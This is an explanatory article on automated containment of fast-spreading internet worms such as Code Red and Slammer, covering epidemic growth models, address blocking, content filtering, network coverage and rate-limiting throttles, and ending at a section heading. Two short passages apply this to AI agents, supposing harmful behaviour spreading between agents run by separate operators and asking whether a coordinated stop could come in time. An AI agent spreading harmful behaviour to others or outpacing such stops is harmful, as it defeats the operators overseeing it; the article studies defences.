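# Automated containment of fast-spreading internet worms, and what it implies for stopping AI agents

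## Internet worms, and why Code Red and Slammer changed the question

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network with little or no human help. A virus, in the older usage, needs somebody to open a file or pass on a disk, whereas a worm needs only a connection to a machine with the right flaw. Containment means blocking communication between infected and uninfected machines during an outbreak, and automated containment leaves the decision to block to software. Researchers began studying the idea seriously between 2001 and 2003, after two worms, Code Red and Slammer, had spread across the internet faster than the people who ran it could organise a response. AI agents are systems built on a language model that use tools to take actions over many steps, and they may pose a similar problem if harmful behaviour can spread from one agent to others.

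John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center coined the term "worm" in 1982 for harmless programs that moved around a local network doing maintenance, according to *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues. They took the name from the "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel. The first malicious worm to cause wide disruption came in November 1988, when Robert T. Morris released a 99-line program that infected several thousand machines. According to *Code-Red*, a 2002 case study of the later worm by Moore, Shannon and claffy, Morris released his program at 18:00. About six and a half hours later, at 00:34, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning that there "may be a virus loose on the Internet".

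### How a worm finds and infects machines

Machines on the internet at that time had 32-bit addresses, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Each machine offers its services through numbered ports. A web server, for instance, normally listens on port 80. A random-scanning worm picks an address at random and tries to contact a particular port there, which is called a scan or probe. Most probes find no machine, or one that does not run the software the worm attacks. When a probe reaches a vulnerable program, the worm exploits the flaw and installs a copy of itself, which also begins scanning. Code Red and Slammer both exploited buffer overflows, in which a program accepts a message longer than the memory set aside for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory in a way that lets the sender's code run.

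If N machines are vulnerable, a random probe hits one of them with probability N/2³². For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable machines, that is about one probe in 12,000. With odds this low, the worm's speed depends on how many probes an infected machine can send per second. Early in an outbreak, nearly every hit infects a new machine, and the number of infected machines grows exponentially. Later, more of the hits land on machines that are already infected, and growth slows.

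Moore and colleagues sorted defenses against worms into three kinds, by analogy with infectious disease. Prevention shrinks the vulnerable population before an outbreak, through better-written software and more variety in what people run. Repair, which they call treatment, removes the worm from infected machines and closes the flaw it used. Containment blocks traffic between infected and vulnerable machines without fixing either.

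They argue for containment because repairing machines takes days at best. Somebody has to understand the flaw, write a fix, test it and get it installed. To block a worm, a defender only has to recognise it, and software might do that unaided. Containment can also operate inside the network, where it protects machines whose owners do nothing. This gives people time to make repairs.

### Code Red, July 2001

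On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because every copy mistakenly started its random number generator from the same value, and so probed the same addresses in the same order. A variant without that mistake began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute.

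Moore and colleagues obtained these figures by monitoring a block of almost unused addresses, about one 256th of the whole internet, where nobody had a legitimate reason to send anything. They counted a machine as infected once it had tried to contact at least two nonexistent machines there or on two smaller monitored networks. This method counts addresses rather than machines, which would be badly misleading over a longer period because many providers give customers a new address each time they connect, but the distortion over a single day is small. The length of the peak is unknown because at 16:30 UTC a filter on a campus router, installed to relieve the congestion, also cut off the researchers' main monitor.

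The first outbreak ended because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC and start attacking a White House web address, so most infected machines stopped spreading it in the last hour of the day. Administrators had tried to stop it by hand, each on their own network, by blocking port 80, filtering out messages containing the worm's characteristic text, or cutting infected machines off from the outside. Moore and colleagues judged that these measures gave limited protection to parts of the internet but did not halt the worm. They also concluded from the Code Red data that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours.

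Repair was even slower. Restarting a machine removed the worm, which was held only in memory, but the machine remained vulnerable and could be reinfected within minutes. On 19 July the worm was probing so often that many machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch, and Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, noted that Microsoft's own Windows Update site was among those infected. From 24 July the researchers tested ten thousand of the original victims each day. In the last week of July the patched share rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and a public prediction that the worm would return on 1 August. It returned that day and had reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of it. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm's return. It took sixteen days for most machines to be patched, and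 thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

Part of the explanation is who owned them. Among the infected machines that Moore and colleagues could classify, those on home broadband and dial-up connections far outnumbered real web servers. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell as offices closed. The researchers suspected that the machines behind this pattern were desktop computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. A defence that depends on each owner acting will not reach people like these, however much time it has.

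Still, Code Red left time for some human response. Its exponential phase lasted from about 11:00 to 16:30 UTC. Its doubling time, the time the number of infected machines took to double early on, is usually estimated at 37 minutes. That may be too long, since the probe rate and population used to simulate the worm in *Internet Quarantine* imply about 14 minutes. On either figure, an alert administrator had hours to protect a network before most of the infections occurred.

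### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server and a smaller version bundled with other software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. At that rate, one infected machine would grow to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. After about three minutes the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million scans a second, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

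Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to wait for replies. It travelled over TCP, the protocol that carries web pages, which requires an opening exchange before any data can pass. An infected machine sent a connection request to a random address, then waited for a reply or a timeout. Most random addresses have no machine, so most attempts timed out. Code Red ran a hundred of these attempts in parallel, but the case study recorded only about 11 probes a second from each infected machine. Each thread therefore managed roughly one probe every nine seconds and spent nearly all of that time idle. A worm can run more threads, but the operating system's overhead soon cancels the gain. A worm slowed by waiting in this way is called latency-limited.

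Slammer used UDP, a protocol with no opening exchange. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted, with its addressing information, into a single 404-byte packet. Code Red was about 4,000 bytes long, and Nimda, another worm of 2001, about 60,000. Because one packet was enough to infect a vulnerable server, the sender could move on to the next address without waiting for a reply. Only the capacity of its connection limited how fast it could scan. A line carrying 100 megabits a second has room for about 30,000 such packets each second. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports an observed maximum of 26,000 packets a second from one machine and an estimated average of about 4,000 during early growth.

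That average is about 360 times Code Red's probe rate. Slammer had perhaps a fifth as many vulnerable machines to find, so each probe was less likely to succeed, and on these figures it would have spread about 75 times as fast. The researchers, using measured doubling times, put the difference at two orders of magnitude. They warned that such speed was not peculiar to UDP. A TCP worm could send connection requests at full speed and handle the few replies in a separate thread, although it would be harder to write. They also pointed out that speed makes less common software worth attacking, since a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

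Slammer's growth followed the standard curve for a random-scanning worm very closely until limited bandwidth slowed it. New copies had to compete with old ones for saturated links, and some networks collapsed under the load.

The 90% figure is an estimate, since the researchers could not count infected machines in the first minutes. Two errors in Slammer's random number generator caused each copy to cycle through only part of the address space, and many copies never touched the addresses under observation. The researchers worked instead from the total scanning rate, which they could measure because the errors evened out across many copies. Their best record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, broke off for a time after about two minutes and forty seconds. Over the first half hour, their monitors logged 74,856 distinct infected addresses, a lower bound on the number infected.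 These uncertainties are too small to change the conclusion that Slammer spread in minutes rather than hours.

Slammer caused harm through the traffic it generated; it carried no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

### How people responded to Slammer

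Some of the human response is recorded in the mailing list archive of the North American Network Operators Group, where engineers who run large networks compare notes. At 06:19 UTC, fifty minutes after the start, Burnett (2003), in *Level3 routing issues?*, told colleagues puzzled by strange traffic that machines all over the world had been flooding port 1434 on his network since about half past midnight, his time. A little over an hour after the start, Vig (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, identified the cause as a new worm attacking SQL Server. By then the flood was hampering the response. At 06:38, an operator signing as hc (2003) reported in the *Level3 routing issues?* thread that a router had locked up and that he could no longer log in to it remotely.

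Leber (2003) soon reported in *Re: New worm / port 1434?* that the network company Hurricane Electric had temporarily blocked the port. At 07:03 Ashdown (2003), in another reply with the same title, urged others to block it in both directions. An hour later Coates (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, still thought the worm was an old one and pointed to an advisory from 1996. CERT/CC, the coordination centre responsible for issuing formal warnings, published *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) at 17:01 UTC, eleven and a half hours after the outbreak began.

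One mailing list is a small sample, and some operators surely acted without writing to it. Moore and colleagues, who could observe the traffic directly, found that many sites had begun filtering port 1434 within an hour. They described this response as quick, and by ordinary standards it was. The filtering relieved congestion but did not limit the number of machines infected, because even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had reached almost all of them. Moore and colleagues added that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, there would have been no flood to filter, and defenders might have needed hours or days to identify the attack while more than 75,000 compromised machines lay dormant.

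Slammer was easy to filter. Its packets were easy to recognise, existing routers could drop them, and hardly anything important on the internet used port 1434, so almost everything the filters discarded was worm traffic. Operators could therefore block it before investigating further. Code Red was harder to filter because it used port 80, which also carried ordinary web traffic. Some internet providers did block that port in both directions for a while, cutting off both. Had Slammer attacked the web or the system that translates domain names into addresses, the researchers thought that filtering could have done more harm than the worm. Operators would then have had to debate whether to filter at all, and an hour might have been a good response time for humans.

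Moore and colleagues concluded from this that there was "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond to threats that fast, and that defence had to become automatic. Three of them had predicted very fast worms before Slammer appeared, so they were not neutral judges, but the timings support their conclusion about stopping an outbreak in progress. The timings do not show that human decisions were useless, because a patch for the flaw had existed since the previous July. Administrators had about six months to install it before Slammer appeared, then about three minutes to contain the worm, and many did neither.

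### The same question for AI agents

The filtering of port 1434 was a distributed stop, one that takes effect only if many independent operators or machines each carry it out. Nobody could order it for the whole internet. Engineers at separate companies noticed the problem, compared observations, agreed on a remedy and applied it one network at a time. This took about an hour, and they had almost nothing to disagree about.

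Companies and individuals now run AI agents that read one another's messages and act on them, and these operators are as separate as the network engineers were. Whether harmful behaviour can spread among such agents nearly as fast as a worm is an empirical question, and a language model takes far longer to read and act on a message than Slammer took to send a packet. But if harmful behaviour does spread between agents run by many operators, can a stop that requires those operators to confer come in time?

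## How quickly a response must come, and how much of the network it must cover

The time available to stop a worm depends on how fast it spreads and what the countermeasure does once in effect. For worms that probe random addresses, such as Code Red and Slammer, a short equation from epidemiology gives a usable estimate of that time. The equation is less useful for working out how many networks must take part in containment, so researchers used simulations for that.

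### How a random-scanning worm grows

The model treats every vulnerable machine as either infected or susceptible, and assumes that infected machines reach the others at random. Write i for the fraction of the N vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time t, and β for the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. Then

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

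The left side is how fast the infected fraction is rising. On the right, each infected machine contacts β vulnerable machines per unit of time. A fraction i of those already carry the worm, so only β(1 − i) of the contacts produce new infections. Multiplying by i gives the total for all infected machines, as a fraction of the vulnerable machines.

The solution is

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

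where T is the moment at which the worm has infected half the vulnerable machines. Plotted against time, the curve is S-shaped. While 1 − i is close to 1, the infected population doubles every ln 2/β. Growth is steepest at T and slows afterwards. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the same curve for Code Red, writing K where others write β, and found that it matched one site's records of incoming probes reasonably well.

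For a random-scanning worm, β = rN/2³², where r is the number of probes an infected machine sends per second and N/2³² is the chance that a probe hits a vulnerable machine. Because only the product of r and N matters, a worm with half as many targets and twice the probe rate grows just as fast. Patching therefore protects the patched machines and also slows the worm's spread among the rest. If administrators patch half the vulnerable machines before an outbreak, the worm's doubling time doubles.

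A worm's growth rate is only a rough guide to the number of machines it can infect. Staniford and colleagues fitted a contact rate of 1.8 per hour to Code Red's July 2001 outbreak and only 0.7 to its return on 1 August. Since the worm's code had not changed, they inferred that the vulnerable population had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier size. Moore and Shannon tested machines directly and found about a third patched when the worm returned, which suggests a smaller drop.

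Moore and colleagues' *Internet Quarantine* uses round numbers based on Code Red, r = 10 and N = 360,000, which give a β of about 0.00084 per second, or three per hour. An infected machine therefore takes 1/β, or just under 20 minutes, on average to find another. The infected population doubles faster, every 14 minutes, because each new victim starts searching as soon as it is infected.

Starting from a single machine, this simulated Code Red would take about 4.2 hours to infect half the population. In the first 2.7 hours, it would infect less than 1%. A defender gains the most by acting during this early period, when there is the least evidence to act on.

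### Blocking addresses and filtering content

Moore and colleagues define a containment system's reaction time as the time from an infection until the block against it is active. This includes detecting the infection, telling every participant and switching on the block. They compared two kinds of block. One refuses all traffic from the addresses of machines known to be infected. The other refuses any message, from any machine, that matches the worm's signature, a pattern of content that identifies the worm.

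Their first simulations assumed favorable conditions for the defenders, with every vulnerable machine taking part and receiving each warning at the same instant. A probe that reached a susceptible machine infected it immediately. The researchers took 24 hours as the minimum time specialists would need to develop and distribute a repair, and recorded how much of the population the worm had infected by then.

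Moore and colleagues simulated each case at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, the level of infection that 95% of the runs did not exceed. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80%. A worm that happens to find several victims in its first minutes stays ahead, and they argued that a system designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. They counted a defence as completely effective if it held infection to 1%, or 3,600 machines.

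Address blocking met that standard when the reaction time was under 20 minutes, which is how long an infected machine needs to find another. If defenders block each infected machine after a reaction time R, it reaches βR vulnerable machines first. When βR is less than one, each generation of infections is on average smaller than the one before, and the outbreak dies out. With a reaction time of 10 minutes, each infected machine infects half a machine on average, and an outbreak that starts with one machine ends with about two. At 19 minutes it ends with about 22, which is still negligible in a population of 360,000. The epidemic threshold is the point where βR equals one, so R equals 1/β.

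Infections rose steeply as the reaction time went from 20 to 30 minutes, and with a reaction time of two hours the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. Moore and colleagues overstated the worm's eventual spread when they added that any reaction time above 20 minutes would let it infect all of them. In the standard theory of epidemics, if β is the infection rate and each infected machine is active for a time R, the fraction z of vulnerable machines that the worm finally infects satisfies z = 1 − e^(−βRz). For a reaction time of 30 minutes this gives about 59%, because the defenders cut off the last infected machines before those machines find the remaining targets. For two hours it gives 99.8%.

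Content filtering allowed much longer, about two hours. A single signature stops every copy of the worm, so the defenders have to react only once, and their reaction time is counted from the first infection. The worm grows unchecked until the filter is active and then cannot spread, so the time available is the time it needs to grow from one machine to 3,600. That is ln(3,600)/β, or 2.7 hours in an average outbreak. The simulated figure is nearer two hours because some outbreaks start from several machines at once, or find their first victims unusually quickly, and so reach 3,600 sooner.

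Delay also affects the two methods differently. A filter that arrives late still protects every machine the worm has not yet reached. Address blocking that is always late never catches up, because new infections appear faster than defenders remove old ones. Address blocking also requires defenders to repeat detection and warning for each of thousands of machines.

Address blocking still has advantages. Defenders could do it with the equipment of the time, and they needed to know only which machines were behaving as if infected, not what the worm looked like. A mistake cuts off only one uninfected machine. Content filtering requires a person or program to produce a signature that matches the worm and little else, and it depends on every copy of the worm looking alike. If a worm changes its content each time it copies itself, each infected machine may need its own signature. Moore and colleagues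 noted that filtering would then perform no better than address blocking, so the time allowed for a response would shrink from two hours to 20 minutes.

Like a content filter, the block on port 1434 stopped every copy of Slammer with one rule. Many operators applied it within an hour, which would have been soon enough to contain the simulated Code Red if every operator had applied such a block.

### Which figure to use for Code Red

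Moore and colleagues' article on Slammer gives a doubling time of 37 minutes for the real Code Red, compared with 14 minutes in the simulation. Part of this gap probably comes from confusing two measures of growth. In their case study of Code Red, the curve fitted to the July outbreak has a contact rate (β) of 1.6 per hour. For that curve, 1/β is 37.5 minutes, but the doubling time, ln 2/β, is 26 minutes. The published 37 minutes looks like 1/β mislabeled as the doubling time. The fit by Staniford and colleagues gives a doubling time of 23 minutes.

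*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, also gives figures for Code Red that don't agree. It estimates that the worm made about six scans a second and doubled about every 40 minutes, but at that scan rate, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, it would have doubled every 23 minutes.

The real doubling time was therefore perhaps 23 to 26 minutes, compared with 14 in the simulation. An average of six probes a second per machine, rather than ten, would explain most of the gap, but the case study observed about eleven. Either way, the simulated worm spread faster than the real one, so the allowances of 20 minutes and two hours are too strict for the Code Red of July 2001.

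The table below shows the same calculation for several worms. The last column gives the average time a worm takes to spread from one machine to 1% of the vulnerable population, which is roughly the time available for content filtering.

| Worm | Doubling time | Limit for address blocking (1/β) | Time to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red as simulated (10 probes a second) | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.7 hours |
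| Code Red as fitted in the case study (β = 1.6 per hour) | 26 minutes | 37.5 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| Code Red if it really doubled in 37 minutes | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| Simulated worm at 100 probes a second | 83 seconds | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Simulated worm at 1,000 probes a second | 8.3 seconds | 12 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Slammer (75,000 machines) | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | 81 seconds |

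People who were watching for a worm and already had a way to warn one another might have filtered it in time in any of the Code Red rows, but not in any of the rows for faster worms.

### Faster worms

Both limits are proportional to 1/β, so a worm that probes ten times as fast leaves a tenth of the time to respond. Moore and colleagues also simulated this, still assuming that every machine took part. To keep a worm that sends 100 probes a second from infecting more than 10% of the population, address blocking had to react within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18 minutes.

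Neither figure is exact. The formula gives a threshold of two minutes for address blocking against this worm, and a reaction time of three minutes would eventually let it infect more than half the population, so the published figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The study gives 18 minutes twice, once as the time needed to hold the worm to 10% and once as the time needed to hold it to 1%. The 10% version must be correct, because an average outbreak from a single machine reaches 1% in 16 minutes and 10% in 21, and the 95th percentile is always faster than the average.

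Against a hypothetical worm sending 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to react within two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that any system for detecting and responding to worms should aim to react within one to two minutes at most, even if everybody took part. Their hypothetical worm doubles every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly as fast as Slammer, which probed faster but had fewer machines to find.

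For Slammer, the calculation can start from the doubling time of 8.5 seconds reported by CAIDA, the internet measurement group in San Diego, without knowing the probe rate. Dividing by ln 2 gives a 1/β of about 12 seconds, or between 11 and 14 allowing for measurement error. To contain Slammer by blocking addresses, a system would have had to detect each infected machine, tell every other network and activate the block within those 12 seconds. A content filter would have had about 80 seconds from the first infection to hold the worm to 1% of 75,000 machines, and about 110 seconds to hold it to 10%. Weaver and colleagues similarly concluded from the traffic records that defenders had "30 seconds to 1 minute to do something".

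The probe rate gives a check on the doubling time. At the estimated average of 4,000 probes a second, 75,000 vulnerable machines imply a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) reports an average of 4,700 packets a second from 46 infected machines at two sites, which implies 8.4 seconds. The data are too rough to expect such close agreement, since those two sites probably had better connections than most and 75,000 is a lower bound on the population. Still, the model is clearly consistent with the measurements.

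By this estimate, a response time of an hour was about 45 times too long. Responding within 12 seconds would have been hard even with software. Sending the warning would be quick, because a packet crosses the internet in about a tenth of a second on average, according to the measurements that Staniford and colleagues used. Most of the time would go on gathering enough evidence to be confident that the warning was true.

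### How much of the network must take part

All these limits assume that the block is in place everywhere. To test partial coverage, Moore and colleagues built a map of the internet as it stood on the day of the Code Red outbreak. The map contained 11,582 autonomous systems, which are separately run networks belonging to organizations such as internet providers, companies and universities. They assigned 338,652 of the machines infected by Code Red to their networks, leaving out those whose network was ambiguous. They assumed that traffic between any two machines took the shortest route across the map. When several routes were equally short, they chose the one through the best-connected networks, though other ways of breaking ties made no significant difference.

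They tried two ways of deploying content filters. In one, randomly selected networks filtered traffic at the edge of their customers' systems, which protected those customers but did not filter traffic passing through to other networks. In the other, the networks with the most connections filtered everything that crossed them, including traffic between other networks. Both used a two-hour reaction time, which was fast enough to keep the simulated Code Red below 1% when everyone took part.

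When customers of 75% of the networks filtered traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of all vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 20 best-connected networks filtered, it infected a minority, and with the top 40 filtering it infected less than 5%. The best-connected networks contained the worm better because they could block more of the paths between vulnerable machines. The top ten covered 88.3% of those paths, while filters at the edges of three-quarters of all networks covered 74.6%.

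Reacting faster could not make up for incomplete coverage when a worm spread quickly enough. With the 100 best-connected networks filtering, a worm that sent 100 probes a second infected 18% of the vulnerable machines even when the filters reacted in under a second. A worm that sent 60 probes a second infected 10%. The fastest worm this deployment could hold to 1% sent about 30 probes a second, three times the rate of the simulated Code Red. Filtering by the customers of half of all networks could not hold even Code Red to 10%, although it involved more than 5,000 networks.

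Moore and colleagues attributed the 18% to the few paths that remained open. They wrote that the 100 networks blocked 99.7% of the paths between machines, leaving 0.3% open. In their coverage table, however, 99.7% is the figure for paths between networks, and 98.9% is the figure for paths between machines. If the table is right, 1.1% of the paths between machines remained open, nearly four times the share given in the text.

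Even 1.1% looks too small to produce such a result if the open paths were scattered evenly, because the worm's contact rate would fall to 1.1% of its normal value. At 100 probes a second, one infected machine would then become about 1,800 in a day, only half a percent of the population. Starting from a few infected machines instead of one would still produce far too few infections. The open paths were probably clustered. When every network on the map filtered, 0.7% of the paths between machines remained open, presumably because machines inside the same network can reach each other without crossing its border. A worm that gets into a large network can then spread through it at close to full speed, and needs only an occasional open route to reach the next one.

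A distributed stop of this kind therefore needs only a fairly small group of the internet's operators, those whose networks carry traffic for everybody else. Nearly all of them must take part, however, and each must also deal with spread inside its own network. Moore and colleagues expected that internet providers would have to cooperate extensively, and called organising this within minutes "daunting". A quick response could make up for some gaps in coverage against the simulated Code Red, but not against a worm ten times as fast.

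### Where the model goes wrong

The equation assumes that every infected machine is equally likely to reach any other. Some worms break this assumption by probing nearby addresses more often than distant ones. Moore and colleagues thought a higher β would represent such worms well enough. Staniford and colleagues were less confident, because the result depends on how unevenly vulnerable machines are spread across the address space. They regarded a proper model as significantly more difficult. The coverage results support their caution, because a single average contact rate cannot represent a worm that spreads freely inside some networks and hardly at all between them.

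The equation also describes an average outbreak and leaves out the effect of luck. The difference between 55% and 80% infected after four hours came only from luck in choosing targets, since every simulated machine probed at the same rate. Real machines probe at very different rates. Witty was a later worm that, like Slammer, fitted in one packet. Staniford and colleagues estimated that over 60% of the machines it infected sent between 11 and 60 packets a second, while the fastest 5% sent at least 1,000. An outbreak can spread much faster than the equation predicts if one of the first victims happens to have a fast connection.

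Finally, β does not stay constant. According to Weaver and colleagues, Slammer followed the curve for only about the first 40 seconds before congestion slowed it. Zou, Gong and Towsley pointed out in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (2002) that the number of Code Red probes fell during the last hours of 19 July, before the worm's programmed halt at midnight UTC. The simple model cannot produce this fall because its infected machines stay infected and keep probing at the same rate.

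The expanded model added two things to the simple one: people patching, filtering and disconnecting machines during the outbreak, and a probe rate that dropped as the worm congested the network. Staniford and colleagues had concluded from the simple model that Code Red had reached nearly all the vulnerable machines by about 19:00 UTC. The expanded model put the share at roughly 60%. A model with more adjustable parts usually fits better, so the 60% is not certain, but any model has to account for the observed fall in the number of probes. That fall also suggests that people's actions reduced the damage from Code Red, though they did not stop it.

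The simple model tends to exaggerate how many machines a worm finally reaches, because it leaves out congestion and human countermeasures. These act mostly late in an outbreak, so they have much less effect on the time available to respond at the start, which depends on early growth. Luck and local clustering can make that time shorter than the formula suggests, so a designer who wants a margin of safety should plan for less time than 1/β.

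### The shortest times researchers predicted

Researchers thought a worm could spread even faster than Slammer. Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had estimated that a well-designed worm could infect most vulnerable machines on the internet in about 15 minutes, and a more extreme design almost all vulnerable servers in under 30 seconds. In 2004, several of the same researchers wrote that they had "grossly over-estimated" the 30-second figure. In their new simulations, a worm infected 95% of one million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. They estimated that a worm using TCP would reach 95% in 1.3 seconds.

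Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, found that these times could be even shorter. Under the same bandwidth assumptions, he estimated that a worm could spread nearly twice as fast among a million machines, and five times as fast in a test on 2,500 machines for which he had more complete data on delays.

All of these estimates are calculated. Staniford and colleagues noted in 2004 that nobody had reported such a worm in the wild, and they assumed an attacker with unusually good information and connections. They offered the estimates partly as a worst case for testing defences. Half a second is only about five times the average time a packet takes to cross the internet, so there is almost no time to detect the worm and even less to warn anyone else.

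A fast and careful worm may look harmless from any single site. Detecting it would mean comparing observations from several sites, and the worm would already have spread before the comparison was complete. Staniford and colleagues observed that a monitoring system at one site might recognise the worm early, but it would still have to send useful information to the rest of the network within a second. They concluded that defenders would probably have to delay suspicious traffic before they knew whether it came from a worm, and release it once they had decided that it did not.

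## Slowing new connections by default

Delaying suspicious traffic before anybody has identified a worm requires a simple way to tell which traffic is suspicious. Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, proposed one in *Throttling Viruses* in 2002, before Slammer appeared. He observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while an uninfected machine makes connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. Limiting how quickly a machine can connect to new destinations should therefore slow a worm a great deal while hardly affecting uninfected machines.

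He called this limit a virus throttle, using "virus" to cover worms as well. Most defences of the time tried to keep harmful programs out of a machine, whereas the throttle acts on what leaves it. A worm can still infect a throttled machine, but it can hardly spread from there.

This design avoids much of the delay that made Slammer so hard to contain. Each machine limits its own new connections, so no warning has to reach other networks, and the limit is already in force when an outbreak starts.

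### How the throttle works

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a version that controls how many TCP connection requests leave a machine. It keeps a list of up to five recently contacted addresses, called the working set, and a delay queue for requests that have to wait.

When a program asks to connect to an address in the working set, the throttle sends the request at once. If the address is new and the set has a free place, the throttle adds the address and sends the request at once. If the address is new and the set is full, the request joins the delay queue.

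Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others waiting for the same address. That address enters the working set, replacing the oldest one if the set is full. If the queue is empty and the working set is full, the throttle drops the oldest address to make room for the next new one. A machine can therefore connect without limit to five recent destinations, but to only about one new destination a second.

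If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine, including those to familiar addresses. In the versions HP designed for practical use, it also alerts the user or an administrator.

Suppose someone has been using a mail server, a file server and three websites, which together fill the working set. After a second without requests, the throttle drops the oldest address. She then opens a news page that needs material from four servers, none of them in the working set. The request to the news site takes the free place and is sent immediately. The other three wait in the queue, and the throttle releases them one at a time over the next three seconds, so some pictures appear slightly late. The news site is still in the working set, so further requests to it go through without delay, and the queue never holds more than three requests.

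Suppose a worm on the same machine tries 20 new addresses every second. The throttle releases one request a second, so the queue grows by 19 a second and reaches 100 after a little over five seconds. By then the worm has contacted about five machines instead of a hundred. The throttle then cuts the machine off, and its owner can't use the network until someone investigates.

### Why delay makes a false alarm cheap

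The throttle delays connections on weak evidence, a single new contact too many, because a mistaken delay makes somebody wait only a second or two. Cutting an uninfected machine off from the network does much more harm, so the cut-off requires much stronger evidence, a backlog of 100.

Williamson, Twycross and two colleagues reported a small trial in the March 2003 issue of the trade magazine Virus Bulletin. They throttled all the TCP connections of three users for two months. Of about 82,400 connections, 97.8% were not delayed. Most of the rest waited one second, and one waited five seconds, the longest delay. The delay averaged 26 milliseconds across all connections. According to the researchers, the users did not notice the delays, probably because networks produce delays of that size anyway.

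The throttle delayed 1,760 connections in the trial, or about ten per user per day. If it had dropped them instead, each user would have had about ten failed connections a day, and people would soon have switched it off.

The queue never held more than five requests during the trial, and it takes 100 to trigger the cut-off. Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulated throttle, which flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm. They described these results as preliminary and were still running a larger trial on a gateway shared by many users. Three people at a computer research laboratory don't represent all network users, but the wide gap between their normal use and the cut-off is encouraging.

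Network scanners, web crawlers and the servers that look up domain names normally contact many different machines quickly, and the HP researchers accepted that they would be difficult to throttle. An AI agent gathering information from the web might behave the same way. The researchers also had trouble with two kinds of Windows traffic, one for finding the names of other machines and one for file sharing, because both produced bursts of packets to many destinations.

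### How fast it stopped worms

Twycross and Williamson measured stopping times by infecting a Windows 2000 computer and recording how long the delay queue took to reach 100. They used Nimda, a 2001 worm, and a harmless test worm whose scanning speed they could set. They also tested Slammer against a version of the throttle that treats each UDP packet as a connection attempt. The table combines their results with those for slower test worms in the Virus Bulletin article. The last column gives 100/(r − 1), the number of seconds the queue would take to fill if a worm made r evenly spaced attempts a second.

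| Program | Attempts per second | Measured time to stop | Connections allowed first | Time if evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106.1 s | 104 | 100 s |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 s | 25 | 25 s |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 s | 11 | 11.1 s |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 | 5.3 s |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 | 2.6 s |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 | 1.0 s |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 | 0.84 s |
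| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.50 s |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.12 s |

The faster a worm scans, the sooner the throttle stops it and the fewer machines it reaches before then. Usually, a faster worm leaves defenders less time to respond.

The fastest programs stopped sooner than their listed rates can explain. At 850 packets a second, Slammer would send only 17 packets in 0.02 seconds, not the 100 needed to fill the queue. The test worm probably sent each second's attempts in a burst and then waited, which would produce times close to those in the table. Nimda's true rate is also uncertain, because the table lists 120 attempts a second but the Virus Bulletin article elsewhere gives 300 to 400. At 400, the queue would fill in the measured quarter of a second. The practical result is the same either way, because worms this fast would be stopped in under a second even if their attempts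 were evenly spaced.

The number of connections a throttle allows matters more than how long it takes to stop the worm. Code Red sent about 11 probes a second, so a throttle would have cut off each infected machine after about ten seconds and ten new contacts. Only about one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, so ten contacts would have infected less than a thousandth of a machine on average, far below the epidemic threshold of one. A slower worm making two attempts a second would reach 104 contacts before the throttle stopped it, but would still infect less than a hundredth of a machine on average. Throttles on every machine would have ended the Code Red outbreak almost immediately.

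### When only some machines have it

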